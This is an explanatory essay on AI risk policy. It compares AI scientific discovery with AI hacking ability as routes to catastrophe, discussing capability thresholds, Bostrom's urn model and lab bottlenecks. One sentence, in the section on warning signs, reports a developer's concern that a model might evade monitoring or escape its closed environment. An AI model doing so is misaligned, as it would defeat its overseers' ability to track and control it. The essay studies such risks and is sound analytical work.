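# Scientific discovery by AI as a catastrophic risk, compared with AI hacking ability as a warning sign

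## What is being compared, and what is a "break-glass" threshold?

Scientific discovery is one way advanced artificial intelligence (AI) might contribute to a catastrophe. An AI system that does original research could discover or invent something that makes mass killing or a sudden seizure of power much easier, and nobody might have a defence ready. AI developers and governments have so far publicly shown more alarm about cyber capability, which means finding flaws in software and turning them into working attacks. Hacking can do great harm on its own, and skill at it might also indicate how close AI is to posing other dangers.

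The comparison became practical on 7 August 2026, when OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that its forthcoming model Astra had reached the most severe level it sets for hacking. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was the company's first model to reach that level.

### How a flaw becomes an attack, and how people repair it

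A software flaw is a mistake that lets a program do something its makers did not intend. For example, a program might set aside memory for a name of 100 characters but never check how long the name is. A longer name spills over into neighbouring memory, and someone who chooses the extra characters carefully can sometimes make the computer run them as instructions. To cause harm, an attacker has to find the flaw, write an input that triggers it reliably (an exploit), get that input to a machine that runs the program, and then use that access to reach the real target, such as a store of passwords or the controls of a water pump. Well-defended systems have several barriers in a row, so the attacker often needs a chain of exploits.

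Once somebody reports the flaw to the people who maintain the program, they add the missing length check, test the change and publish it as an update, or patch. Everyone who runs the program then has to install it. A zero-day is a flaw unknown to those who could fix it, so called because they have had zero days to prepare. After a patch is published, the flaw is no longer a zero-day, but attackers can compare the old code with the new to find the mistake, then target machines whose owners are slow to update. Much ordinary cybercrime needs no zero-days. The Federation of American Scientists' *January 2026 AI Cyber Global Risk* (2026) summarises a meeting whose participants agreed that criminals and state-backed groups still relied mainly on deceptive messages, stolen passwords and known flaws, because these kept working.

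Only the strongest models can do the skilled part of hacking. OpenAI's plain-language account of its threshold describes a model that, with the right tools, can find unknown flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. The same skill helps the people who write patches, and participants at the Federation's meeting expected AI to strengthen them too. *How big a cybersecurity threat are the latest AI models, really?* (Hulick, 2026) calls the contest between attackers and defenders a game of cat-and-mouse that AI is speeding up.

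### Discovery, invention and faster work

A scientific discovery is a new finding about the world that holds up when checked. An invention is a device, substance or procedure that does something nobody could do before. An AI system that screens ten million molecules overnight, using a standard method to predict which will bind to a protein, is doing known work faster, whereas one that works out a new way for molecules to bind has made a discovery. The line between faster work and invention is blurred, because screening on that scale may find a drug that no chemist would have found by hand. For judging danger, the useful test is whether the result makes possible something that no expert could do before. OpenAI draws much the same line for biology, ranking the ability to help a beginner make a known weapon below the ability to help an expert develop a new one.

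Finding a zero-day is a small discovery, but it belongs with cyber capability because it reveals a fact about one program, and security researchers already know most of the methods for finding such facts. A few cases fit both categories. For example, finding a mathematical weakness in a widely used cipher is a discovery in mathematics that hackers could exploit.

A dangerous discovery is new knowledge or an invention that makes it much easier to cause catastrophic harm or a sudden shift of power. It might come from a human team using an AI assistant, or from automated research, in which AI systems do the work of skilled human researchers, including research on AI itself.

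Most testing for dangerous abilities measures uplift, which is how much more a person or group can do with an AI system than without it. The result depends on what people use instead of the system. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) compares a beginner who has the model with one who has the tools of 2021. A fixed baseline like this is useful because if testers compared each model only with the one before, every step could look small while the total grew large. For known methods, the experiment is easy to design: testers give the same task to one group with the model and another with a search engine. It is much harder to design for a discovery, because nobody can set the second group a task that no one yet knows to be possible.

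### Catastrophic and transformative effects

Catastrophic effects are harms so large that a society struggles to absorb them. The usual example is an engineered pathogen that spreads easily and kills millions. Transformative effects change how people live, and need not involve a disaster. The essay *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) quotes Dario Amodei, the head of the AI developer Anthropic, hoping that AI might enable the "prevention and treatment of nearly all natural infectious diseases". A sudden shift of power is hard to place in either category, because a state or company that gains a decisive invention may have everyone else at its mercy from then on, even if nobody dies at the time.

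There is no agreed threshold even for plain disasters. OpenAI defines "severe harm" as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Researchers whose risk estimates appear in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) define "catastrophic" as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in damage. In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, Karnofsky (2024) looked for threats with a nontrivial chance of doing more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial chance of doing more than $10 billion.

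These differences could bias a comparison between hacking and discovery. A cyberattack that cost $150 billion and killed no one would be a catastrophe by the measure in Axios, but probably not by OpenAI's. A new pathogen that killed 50,000 people would easily meet OpenAI's definition, but would meet the other only if it also caused enough economic damage.

### A route to harm and a warning of harm

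Someone who finds AI hacking alarming may mean that hacking could itself cause a catastrophe, for instance by disabling power grids and hospitals together. Supporting that claim requires an account of who attacks, what breaks, and how many people suffer before repairs are made. Or the person may mean that a model this good at hacking is probably close to doing something worse in another field. Here hacking is a warning sign, an observable ability that shows a danger is near, whether or not that ability is itself the danger. Using it this way requires some reason to think that the hacking ability will arrive before the worse one, with enough time between them to act.

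So evidence for one claim can be irrelevant to the other. A ruinous cyberattack would show that hacking is a route to harm, but it would be little help in judging whether AI was close to a breakthrough in virology. An ability can also be gravely dangerous but useless as a warning sign, if people first learn of it from the harm it causes.

Existing policies use both ideas, though seldom side by side. OpenAI gives two indicators that an AI system can improve itself. The leading indicator is a superhuman research agent, and the lagging indicator is a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Karnofsky went further and left some dangerous abilities off his list because another ability on it seemed a good proxy or early warning for them. He recognised that AI able to do research on its own in many fields could pose many separate risks,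 but he used AI research as the proxy for all of them. This is sensible if AI systems become good at AI research no later than they become good at the dangerous sciences, but the proxy gives no warning if they become good at a dangerous branch of biology first.

Hacking also has a separate role. OpenAI notes that a model could compromise the company's ability to track every other risk if it could act on its own for long periods and either evade monitoring or escape the closed environment in which the company runs it.

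### If-then commitments, thresholds and safety frameworks

An if-then commitment is a promise that if a model can do X, the developer will have protections Y in place or delay the model. Karnofsky's primer for the Carnegie Endowment, *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), gives the example of a model that can walk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction. Its developer must make sure that consumers can't easily get that help from it. Such a commitment is useful because it settles who acts and how without requiring agreement on when. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) points out that experts' forecasts of AI progress differ by orders of magnitude. The same paper says this approach only partly removes the need for prediction. Somebody still has to guess beforehand which abilities will turn out to be dangerous, and for discoveries that is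 the hardest part.

The "if" is a capability threshold, meaning any level of ability at which a developer's policy calls for stronger safeguards. Karnofsky calls this a "tripwire". Tech Policy Press' *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* lists "intolerable risk thresholds", "critical capability levels" and "red lines" as related concepts. Thresholds can also be based on the computing power used in training, an estimate of risk, or a list of intolerable outcomes instead of ability. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), from an industry body, argues that capability tracks hazard more directly than computing power does and is easier to measure than risk. It concedes that capability alone can miss how people will use a system after its release.

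Only some worrying abilities get a threshold. OpenAI has five tests for the abilities it tracks most closely. The ability must be measurable and have a plausible path to causing harm, and that harm must be severe, impossible to cause with existing tools, and either immediate or beyond remedy. Karnofsky's criteria overlap with these, and he adds that the protections should be hard to build, since an easy fix needs no advance promise. He also discounts harms that defenders can catch up with. If AI made fraud easier, for example, early cases would push banks to spend more on detecting it, perhaps before the losses became very large.

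It is hard to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold, because most tests are much easier than the dangerous task they stand in for. Answering questions about pathogens, for example, is much easier than making a biological weapon. A model that fails such a test is almost certainly not dangerous, but passing doesn't show that it is. Karnofsky therefore proposes "limit evals", the hardest tests anyone could run in practice, such as having the model coach an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making the weapon. If a model does well on those, no practical test can rule out the danger, and he argues that the developer should assume a strong possibility that the model has the dangerous ability.

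A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when a model has them. According to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), twelve companies published or updated one in 2025, and most such efforts remain voluntary. Laws have begun to cover these frameworks, and in May OpenAI (2026) published a second one to show how its practices line up with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act.

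### Breaking the glass

The phrase "break-glass" comes from the manual fire alarm behind a pane of glass, which anyone can reach but should break only in an emergency. Hospitals borrowed the phrase for their computer systems. The Joint NEMA/COCIR/JIRA Security and Privacy Committee's *Break-Glass* (2004), written for makers of medical equipment, used it for emergency access when the normal login fails. The American Medical Association describes a later version that protects sensitive records by requiring staff to authenticate again and give a reason before opening a file. Security or compliance staff track each use.

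People applying the phrase to AI have mostly kept this sense of an override. The software vendor hoop.dev's blog post *Why Break Glass Procedures Matter in AI Governance* uses it for emergency powers to halt, reconfigure or shut down a model. Sysdesign-wiki's *Break-glass escape hatch* uses it for a way to let a person overrule an automated AI check that has gone wrong, such as one blocking an urgent and correct repair. Both use the phrase for something a person does rather than a level of AI ability, and no leading developer's safety framework appears to use it as a formal term.

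A break-glass threshold is a capability level, fixed in advance, that triggers an emergency response when a model crosses it, such as halting training or alerting a government. When a model crosses an ordinary threshold, the company can schedule the work that follows, which includes tightening security and building and testing better filters before release. When a model crosses a break-glass threshold, the company suspends that schedule and may have to tell people outside the company the same day. Unlike someone who breaks the glass on a fire alarm after seeing smoke, whoever writes the threshold has to specify beforehand what evidence will count as an emergency.

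The nearest official term to a "break-glass" threshold is OpenAI's "Critical". The level below it, "High", covers abilities that make existing dangers significantly worse, and calls for safeguards before release. "Critical" covers a new kind of threat "with no ready precedent", and calls for safeguards even during development. OpenAI's guideline is to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls good enough for that level. "Critical" is therefore a break-glass threshold only until those measures are specified. After that, OpenAI can continue development past it, and it works as a very strict ordinary threshold. The framework does not list alerting a government as a response to reaching "Critical". These terms date from April 2025, and Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting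 the framework in August 2026.

Similar terms elsewhere can have different meanings. Google's "critical capability levels", as Karnofsky quoted them in 2024, included significantly helping a non-expert to develop known biological threats, which OpenAI would rate "High". *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a comparison of policies as they stood in 2025, describes "alert thresholds" that come with early-warning tests. With these, the developer draws up its response plan after a model has hit the threshold, whereas a break-glass plan has to exist beforehand.

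Writers on emergency planning come closer to the idea, though they don't use the term. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) suggests that China build capability tests, thresholds and pre-planned safeguards into the first two phases of a four-phase emergency response. Chatham House, the London think tank, recommends "off-the-shelf" or "dormant" agreements that governments could activate in a crisis instead of negotiating from scratch. A US bill would require large developers to keep the technical means to shut a model down completely, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency shutdown order (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House Lawmakers Introduce Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Bill Following OpenAI*).

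## Why might a discovery be more dangerous than the ability to break into computers?

The case for fearing AI that makes discoveries more than AI that hacks rests on four premises:

1. A discovery can create a danger for which no defence exists.
2. Nobody can withdraw a discovery once others know of it.
3. A discovery can give its first holder a decisive lead over everyone else.
4. An AI system that makes discoveries in one field can make them in many.

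The conclusion is that AI capable of scientific discovery could do more harm than AI capable of finding and exploiting software flaws. No prominent writer appears to have explicitly ranked the two, so the argument here is pieced together from writers who each defend part of it.

Amodei's January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* comes closest to arguing that a discovery could be more dangerous than hacking. Biology worries him most by far. He writes less about cyberattacks because they are much less likely to kill people on the scale of a biological attack, and because defenders have at least some hope of keeping up with them if they invest enough. But he is comparing biology with cyberattacks, and much of what he fears in biology requires no discovery, because it involves known weapons and an AI system that walks someone of average ability through a process that now takes an expert.

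The careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours (2025) writes in *Catastrophic AI misuse* that cyberwarfare alone is unlikely to threaten human existence, though a cyberattack might trigger the release of nuclear weapons or expose information useful for a bioweapon. The quantum-computing researcher Michael Nielsen (2026) writes in *Which Future?* that his chief worry about superintelligent AI is that it will discover "recipes for ruin", by which he means simple, immensely destructive recipes that are almost impossible to govern. He doesn't compare this danger with hacking.

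### Inventions that nobody can defend against

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a 2019 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, compares human creativity to drawing balls from an urn. Each ball is an idea, a discovery or an invention. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than any particular care.

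Bostrom's central thought experiment, "easy nukes", starts from the discovery of the nuclear chain reaction. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of it in September 1933, on a walk he took because he was annoyed to read that Lord Rutherford had dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Physicists later found that a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very difficult and expensive to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery, arranged in a certain way, had been enough to make one.

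Szilard would have wanted to keep this secret. But to persuade other physicists to stop publishing, he would have had to tell them why, which would have spread the secret further. If the US government then closed every physics department, students shut out of their field would guess at the reason, and scientists abroad would make the same discovery independently. Confiscating glass and batteries would fail too, because people would still have hidden stocks and could find fragments everywhere. Among the millions of people now able to destroy a city, hundreds probably would, out of hatred, revenge, greed or curiosity. In Bostrom's optimistic version, people abandon the cities, give up electricity and glass, and live under constant surveillance. In the pessimistic version, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody has the means to build more.

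Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot watch their populations closely enough to stop nearly every individual or small group from breaking the law, and they have no reliable way to solve global coordination problems when vital security interests are at stake. People's motives also vary widely, and a few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so harmed them greatly. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a drop in global GDP of more than half that lasts over a decade.

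Easy nukes are an example of a Type-1 vulnerability, in which individuals or small groups can cause mass destruction too easily. What counts as too easy depends on how much damage they could do. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one bulky bomb of a few kilotons, most cities would probably survive. If the same team could instead make a biological agent in a year that killed billions after a single release, Bostrom expects that somebody would destroy civilisation within a few years.

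In a Type-2a vulnerability, powerful actors have an incentive to use their destructive abilities. Bostrom's example is a "safe first strike". If a new technology made missile submarines easy to track, each nuclear power could hope to disarm the other by attacking first, and each would be afraid to wait. In a Type-2b vulnerability, a great many people each have an incentive to do slight damage. Bostrom imagines a climate several times more sensitive to greenhouse gases, so that ordinary emissions warm the world by 15 or 20 degrees.

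AI hacking could in principle create a Type-1 vulnerability, for instance if anyone with a laptop could disable a country's power grid for months. But it looks less like a black ball because defenders can rewrite the program under attack, whereas vaccines can only partly do the same for the human immune system, and nobody can change the physics of a chain reaction.

Thought experiments show that a discovery with no defense against it is conceivable, but they don't show that nature contains one. Bostrom treats this as an open question, though he says it would be unreasonable to feel confident that his hypothesis is false. Mirror life may be the best real candidate. The molecules in living things have a handedness, like gloves, and the enzymes that break them down depend on it. Amodei explains that organisms built from opposite-handed molecules might be indigestible to everything now alive,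 and in the worst case could crowd out all other life. Scientists who warned of this in 2024 thought that somebody could plausibly create mirror bacteria within one to a few decades. Amodei suggests that an AI system far more capable than those of early 2026 might discover how to make them much sooner, though he stresses that scientists are very unsure whether it can be done and what the effects would be.

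Mirror life is also evidence that people can recognise a black ball before they draw it. Nielsen (2025) reports in *ASI existential risk* that many of the scientists pursuing its basic elements joined in publishing the warning and publicly abandoned the work. Bostrom concedes that his simple urn, where every colour comes as a surprise, does not allow for this, and he suggests imagining that the balls have textures that hint at their colours. But there may be little time to act on the hint. 80,000 Hours points out that only twelve years passed between the first theory of nuclear weapons and the bombing of Hiroshima.

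### Accidents in the research itself

Some discoveries might cause a disaster even if nobody wants to misuse them. Bostrom calls this a Type-0 vulnerability, in which a technology carries a hidden risk and people devastate civilisation by accident when they discover it. In his example, "surprising strangelets", a high-energy physics experiment sets off a process that converts ordinary matter into strange matter and destroys the planet. Physicists have analysed this possibility and found the chance completely negligible, but Bostrom worries that such an analysis can itself contain a mistake.

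Before the Castle Bravo bomb test in 1954, nuclear scientists calculated a yield of 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8. They assumed that only one of the two kinds of lithium in the bomb, lithium-6, would react. The lithium-7 reacted too, and the yield was 15 megatons. Fallout poisoned islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. In 1942, the physicist Edward Teller had raised the possibility that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. His colleagues calculated that it would not, and the first test in 1945 proved them right. If they had made a similar mistake in that calculation, and the atmosphere had been able to burn, the test would have ended all life on land.

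Bostrom uses the Type-0 label only when people would go ahead even if they were well coordinated, because they misjudge the risk. Suppose the Manhattan Project's leaders had calculated a 1% chance of igniting the atmosphere and needed ten more years to be certain. They might still have tested the bomb for fear that Hitler would get one first. Bostrom would count that as a Type-2a vulnerability, because the incentive to race would have led them to accept a known risk.

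Accidents also happen on a smaller scale. Nielsen cites a mousepox virus that researchers engineered in the 2000s, which unexpectedly killed all the mice, including those vaccinated against it. Restricting who may use an AI system would not prevent such an accident, because the person running the experiment has permission to run it and means no harm. An AI system used to find software flaws can also cause accidents, but people can usually shut down the affected machines and restore them from backups.

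Nobody has good data on how likely such surprises are. The philosopher Toby Ord, quoted by 80,000 Hours, estimated a 1 in 30 chance that "unforeseen anthropogenic risks" would cause an existential catastrophe by 2120, but this is one person's judgement about dangers he could not specify.

### Why nobody can take a discovery back

Bostrom writes that people can invent but cannot "un-invent". Attackers don't forget a software flaw once it is patched either, but their knowledge is useless against any machine with the patch. The second premise therefore depends on the first, because a discovery that nobody can withdraw matters much less once there is a good defence against it.

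Bostrom says a vulnerability opens when somebody discovers an easy way to cause mass destruction, and closes when protection becomes reasonably affordable or when people lose the technology that made the destruction possible. If neither happens, the world stays vulnerable permanently. He regards secrecy as a stopgap at best, since others can rediscover whatever one group hides. The Soviet Union, with help from spies, tested an atomic bomb four years after the end of the Second World War, and Bostrom judges that without the spies it would have taken only another year or two.

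Even when knowledge spreads, people may be able to control the materials needed to use it. Ted Taylor, a leading American designer of nuclear weapons, said he knew of a bomb design so simple that he preferred to keep it to himself. According to Nielsen, Taylor's published remarks prompted at least two people to work out plausible designs, yet nobody is known to have built one, perhaps because fissile material is so hard to get. Eight decades after the first nuclear test, only nine states have nuclear weapons. A discovery can't be undone, and it is most dangerous when the materials are as common as glass and batteries.

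An AI model that can rediscover something dangerous is also hard to withdraw. Once a developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, anyone can keep a copy. Nielsen recounts that the biologist Kevin Esvelt and his group spent only a few hundred dollars retraining an open model to be far more helpful in producing pandemic agents. Open models that are good at hacking pose the same problem, but software makers can use them to find and fix flaws. It is less clear what the equivalent defence would be against an unknown weapon.

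### A lead over everyone else

A state that makes a decisive discovery first might be able to dictate terms to the rest of the world. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), written at the US nuclear weapons laboratory in Los Alamos, explains why AI could make such a discovery easier. Its example is the search for a new way to factor large numbers, which could break codes. Half a dozen mathematicians on $20,000 a month might, at the very best, produce one promising idea a year, at a cost of perhaps a million dollars. AI agents could generate and test a thousand new algorithms in a few minutes for a few hundred dollars, an approach the paper calls "scientific strip-mining". Almost all of the algorithms would fail, but that matters little when a computer can check each attempt and the searcher needs only one success.

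The defences a discovery might defeat take decades to replace. Construction of the first Columbia-class missile submarine began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and the US Navy plans to use the class until late in the century. Even modest changes to nuclear warheads typically take a decade. Generous and colleagues list tracking submarines among the problems suited to this kind of search. If a rival found a reliable way to do it, the United States could face something like Bostrom's safe first strike for years. As of November 2025, Generous and colleagues knew of no AI breakthrough that could undermine American military superiority, but they take little comfort from this because another country would try to keep such a breakthrough secret.

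The idea that a discovery could give its holder a decisive lead is hard to reconcile with the claim that discoveries inevitably spread, because the lead is short if rivals can soon find the same thing. A decisive lead has to last long enough to exploit, and its holder has to be willing to exploit it. The American nuclear monopoly was about as dramatic a lead as any in history, but it lasted four years, and the United States didn't use it to take over the world.

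A stock of zero-days also gives its owner an advantage, but that advantage tends to shrink with use, since each attack may reveal the flaw and lead to a patch. A new weapon or sensor might keep working after everyone has learned of it. A lead in AI itself would be more worrying, because it could produce one discovery after another, and rivals who caught up on the first would already be behind on the next. Amodei has this kind of lead in mind when he compares a conflict between a country with very powerful AI and one without it to a war between humans and mice.

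### Many fields at once

Amodei imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", with perhaps 50 million AI workers, each more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, who could divide their efforts among physical technologies, software, cyber operations and statecraft. 80,000 Hours mentions forecasts that advanced AI could fit a century of scientific progress into a decade. Any weapons that depend on that progress would then arrive much sooner.

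Nielsen gives two reasons to expect dangerous discoveries among the useful ones. The first is that deep understanding serves both good and harmful purposes. Quantum mechanics, for example, helped lead to semiconductors, modern molecular biology and nuclear weapons. The second is that the threats known so far are only those that humans, working slowly, have found. He argues that AI that did science ten or a hundred times faster would find things that might have taken people centuries to find, or that they might never have found.

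The chance of a catastrophic discovery rises with the number of discoveries. Suppose, for illustration, that one discovery in 10,000 is a black ball and that each discovery is independent of the others. The chance of at least one black ball in n discoveries is then 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ, which is about 10% for 1,000 discoveries and about 63% for 10,000. This assumes that AI is no better than people at avoiding black balls. If developers could steer their systems away from discoveries that look dangerous, ten times as many discoveries would bring fewer than ten times as many black balls. And if AI only speeds up discoveries that people would have made eventually, the total number of black balls stays the same, but people have less time to prepare for them.

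Some evidence suggests that breadth of knowledge itself helps discovery. Generous and colleagues cite work by Sourati and Evans on important innovations in materials science. When the researchers who knew the different concepts needed for a discovery were several human connections apart, the discovery took more than 50% longer on average, and in some cases over a decade longer. An AI system trained on all the relevant fields doesn't have to wait for those researchers to meet.

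Ability in one scientific field doesn't guarantee equal ability in another. The search that Generous and colleagues describe works where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics or code, but much of biology and chemistry requires slow physical experiments. Hacking also threatens many kinds of targets, because hospitals, banks and power stations all run on software. But finding and fixing software flaws faster would help protect all of them, whereas defences against a new pathogen would have almost nothing in common with defences against a new way of tracking submarines.

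In a later essay on regulation, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei instead describes the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, as the first of several dangers to become real, and writes that biological risks "may soon follow". He wants compulsory outside testing for automated research because such research could accelerate the other risks, including hacking. If he is right, discovery and hacking are partly the same problem, since AI that is good at research could also invent better ways to hack.

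### How long people stay exposed

The lack of a defence matters because people can be harmed for longer. Suppose, for illustration, that a software flaw and a dangerous discovery each do one unit of harm a day. If people take 60 days to patch the flaw, it does 60 units of harm. If nobody has a countermeasure to the discovery for five years, it does 5 × 365 = 1,825 units. Flaws would then have to be about 30 times as frequent as dangerous discoveries to do equal harm.

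In general, the expected harm is n × p × h × d, where n is the number of flaws or discoveries, p is the chance that somebody uses each one, h is the harm per day and d is the number of days before a defence is in place. The example sets p and h to 1, so only the days and the frequency matter. Changing one assumption at a time gives very different answers:

| Assumption | Harm per flaw | Harm per discovery | Flaws that equal one discovery |
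|---|---|---|---|
| The original example | 60 | 1,825 | 30 |
| The discovery does 10 units of harm a day | 60 | 18,250 | 304 |
| A quarter of machines stay unpatched for the full five years | 501 | 1,825 | 3.6 |
| AI finds a countermeasure in 60 days | 60 | 60 | 1 |
| Somebody uses only 1 in 100 dangerous discoveries | 60 | 18 | 0.3 |

The result reverses if the chance of use falls below about 3.3% (60 ÷ 1,825). A single flaw that attackers are certain to exploit then does more harm on average than a dangerous discovery. A low chance is plausible. Amodei thinks the best objection to his own fears is that people who want to kill indiscriminately may lack the patience for a months-long project and may not like a weapon that could also infect them. He still thinks this is flimsy protection, because a single exception would be enough.

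Frequency can also make software flaws the greater danger. Only about 30 exploited flaws would do as much harm as one dangerous discovery, and people find flaws every day, while a dangerous discovery might come once in a generation. If attackers exploited 100 flaws for each dangerous discovery, the flaws would do 6,000 units of harm and the discovery 1,825. Long exposure alone therefore doesn't make discovery the greater danger. The discovery must also do much more harm per day, as Amodei believes a biological attack would.

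The least realistic assumption is that the harm stays constant, because an infection spreads. If the harm started at one unit a day and doubled every 30 days, the total would pass 1,825 units after about 163 days. The outbreak would eventually run out of people to infect, so a countermeasure in the fifth year might save hardly more lives than one in the sixth. For a danger like this, the speed of the response in the first few months matters far more than how long the exposure lasts.

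The total harm also doesn't show whether a society can recover. Thirty attacks that each cause 60 units of harm might leave time to rebuild in between, while a single disaster that causes 1,800 units might destroy the institutions needed to rebuild.

### Does science favour attack or defence?

The same research often produces both a danger and its remedy, but the five-year delay in the example assumes that the remedy comes long after the danger. Nielsen thinks the best sceptical reply to his own argument is that people mostly allow innovation and deal with problems as they appear, as they did with the Montreal Protocol to protect the ozone layer. For every product like asbestos or leaded petrol, he says, there are thousands of innovations whose early problems existing institutions largely overcame. Defenders would have advanced AI too. In biology, Amodei hopes for earlier detection of outbreaks,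 ultraviolet light that disinfects indoor air, better protective equipment and vaccines that scientists can quickly adapt to a new virus.

Fire is an encouraging precedent. Nielsen puts US spending on fire safety, including safer materials, building codes and alarms, at more than $300 billion a year as of 2014. People made their surroundings harder to burn instead of changing matches. He thinks rich societies could do something similar against airborne disease. He repeats a half-joking observation that high-security biological laboratory space costs about as much as San Francisco property, very roughly $1,000 per square foot.

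The main reply is that the defence may be too slow. One person can release a pathogen, which then spreads by itself, while the defence depends on officials, doctors and the public all acting quickly. Amodei expects much of the damage to come before most responses could begin. Nielsen argues that society-wide defences can be put in place only as fast as institutions work, and that AI speeds up the discovery of threats without necessarily speeding up the response. A new drug, for example, typically takes seven to eight years to get through the American or European regulatory process, according to Amodei's essay on regulation. Regulators can move much faster in an emergency, as they did with the Covid vaccines, but factories still have to make the doses and people have to agree to take them.

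Attackers also face delays, since they need equipment, materials and time to experiment. Attack has the advantage only if it needs fewer slow steps than defence. That seems likely for a pathogen that spreads by itself, and less likely for a weapon that needs a large factory. Nielsen argues more generally that nothing in nature guarantees a balance between attack and defence, and that a simple weapon can be very hard to defend against.

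The claim that discovery is the greater danger rests on a contrast between a threat people can repair and one they cannot. A company can send a software patch to millions of machines within hours. But the entrepreneur Steve Blank argues in *Anthropic Mythos* that the Mythos model shifts the advantage towards attackers, at least for a time. Participants at the Federation of American Scientists meeting expected AI to improve patching, but also to bring more impersonation and other attacks that exploit people's trust, which no patch can fix. If defenders fall behind in software too, the claim is weaker.

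Bostrom proposes influencing which inventions come first, by slowing research that makes destruction easier and speeding up research that mainly protects, such as better monitoring of disease outbreaks. Even if people will eventually invent everything possible, a vaccine that exists before the pathogen could save millions of people who would die if it arrived a year after the pathogen. He admits that this offers no lasting solution if destruction keeps its advantage however far technology advances. For those cases he considers extremely effective policing and global governance, and he imagines everyone wearing a tag with cameras and microphones that AI monitors continuously. This surveillance would cost $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world GDP.

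## What stands between a discovery and a catastrophe?

Before a discovery can do harm, somebody has to test it by experiment, get the materials, learn to handle them, produce enough of the result, check that it works outside the laboratory, and use it. The most serious objection to treating AI discovery as a catastrophic risk is that AI could produce thousands of dangerous ideas and still leave most of this hard work undone.

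*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares the work between a discovery and a catastrophe to a ladder leading up to a gate. The gate is the point at which a particular group becomes able to cause a particular harm. The rungs are money, staff, equipment, materials and expertise, and AI can add some of them. A state weapons programme starts near the top and a lone amateur near the bottom, so a model that makes little difference to the amateur may provide the last thing the state programme needs.

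### The steps after an idea

The first obstacle is experiments, because most new ideas are wrong. AI has made ideas easier to produce but not to test. In a survey of 637 scientists by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, about 44% said their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years towards later stages such as experiments and data collection. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* reports that 41% also had a longer backlog of untested hypotheses. The survey recruited people through online panels, so it may have included too many heavy users of AI. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) gives the example of an AI agent that proposes a genetic way to reverse the ageing of cells. The agent can't determine whether the idea works without a test in cells, which grow no faster than before.

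AI doesn't supply materials either. As CSIS points out, a model might explain how to enrich uranium, but the user would still have no centrifuges or uranium.

Another obstacle is tacit knowledge, the know-how that people acquire through practice and struggle to write down. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, the biodefence scholar Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes how Soviet scientists designed an anthrax weapon at an institute in Russia and sent samples and extensive instructions to a factory at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan. The factory's staff could not make the weapon until the designers came to work beside them. Adapting the process to local equipment and conditions then took another three years. Although the state already had the design, the whole effort took five years, and the finished weapon differed from the original.

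Biologists at the research organisation SecureBio think people exaggerate the barrier posed by tacit knowledge. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) estimate that basic bench skills take days to months to learn, while expert judgement, such as diagnosing a failure that nobody has documented, takes years. They argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only the basic skills. Their argument is stronger for known weapons than for discoveries, because someone making something for the first time will keep running into failures that nobody has documented.

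Production, testing and use bring further problems. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley writes that each stage of turning a biological agent into a weapon requires different specialists. Both the American and the Soviet programmes at times ran into contamination they could not overcome. Secrecy makes the work harder, because groups trying to avoid detection tend to organise themselves in ways that stop their members learning from one another.

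Some of the steps that delay ordinary science offer no protection, because a terrorist would ignore them. Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* lists ethical and biosafety approvals, legal agreements to share data and materials, and peer review, each of which can take months or longer. Scientists developing a vaccine could not ignore these steps.

AI now speeds up the early steps most, including reading the literature, proposing hypotheses, designing molecules, planning experiments and analysing results. It helps somewhat with hands-on work by answering questions and diagnosing faults. It helps much less with obtaining materials, running a production line or field testing.

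Every step has to succeed, and perfect help with one step leaves the others as likely to fail as before. If a group has a 50% chance of getting through each of the six steps, its overall chance is 0.5⁶, or about 1.6%. If AI makes one step certain, the overall chance doubles to 3.1%. If AI raises the chance at every step to 70%, the overall chance rises to 11.8%, more than seven times the original. These figures are too low for a determined and competent group, because real groups can retry a failed step and a group that is good at one step is probably good at others. But they suggest that modest help at every step could be more dangerous than perfect help with the idea alone.

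### How much faster the whole project goes

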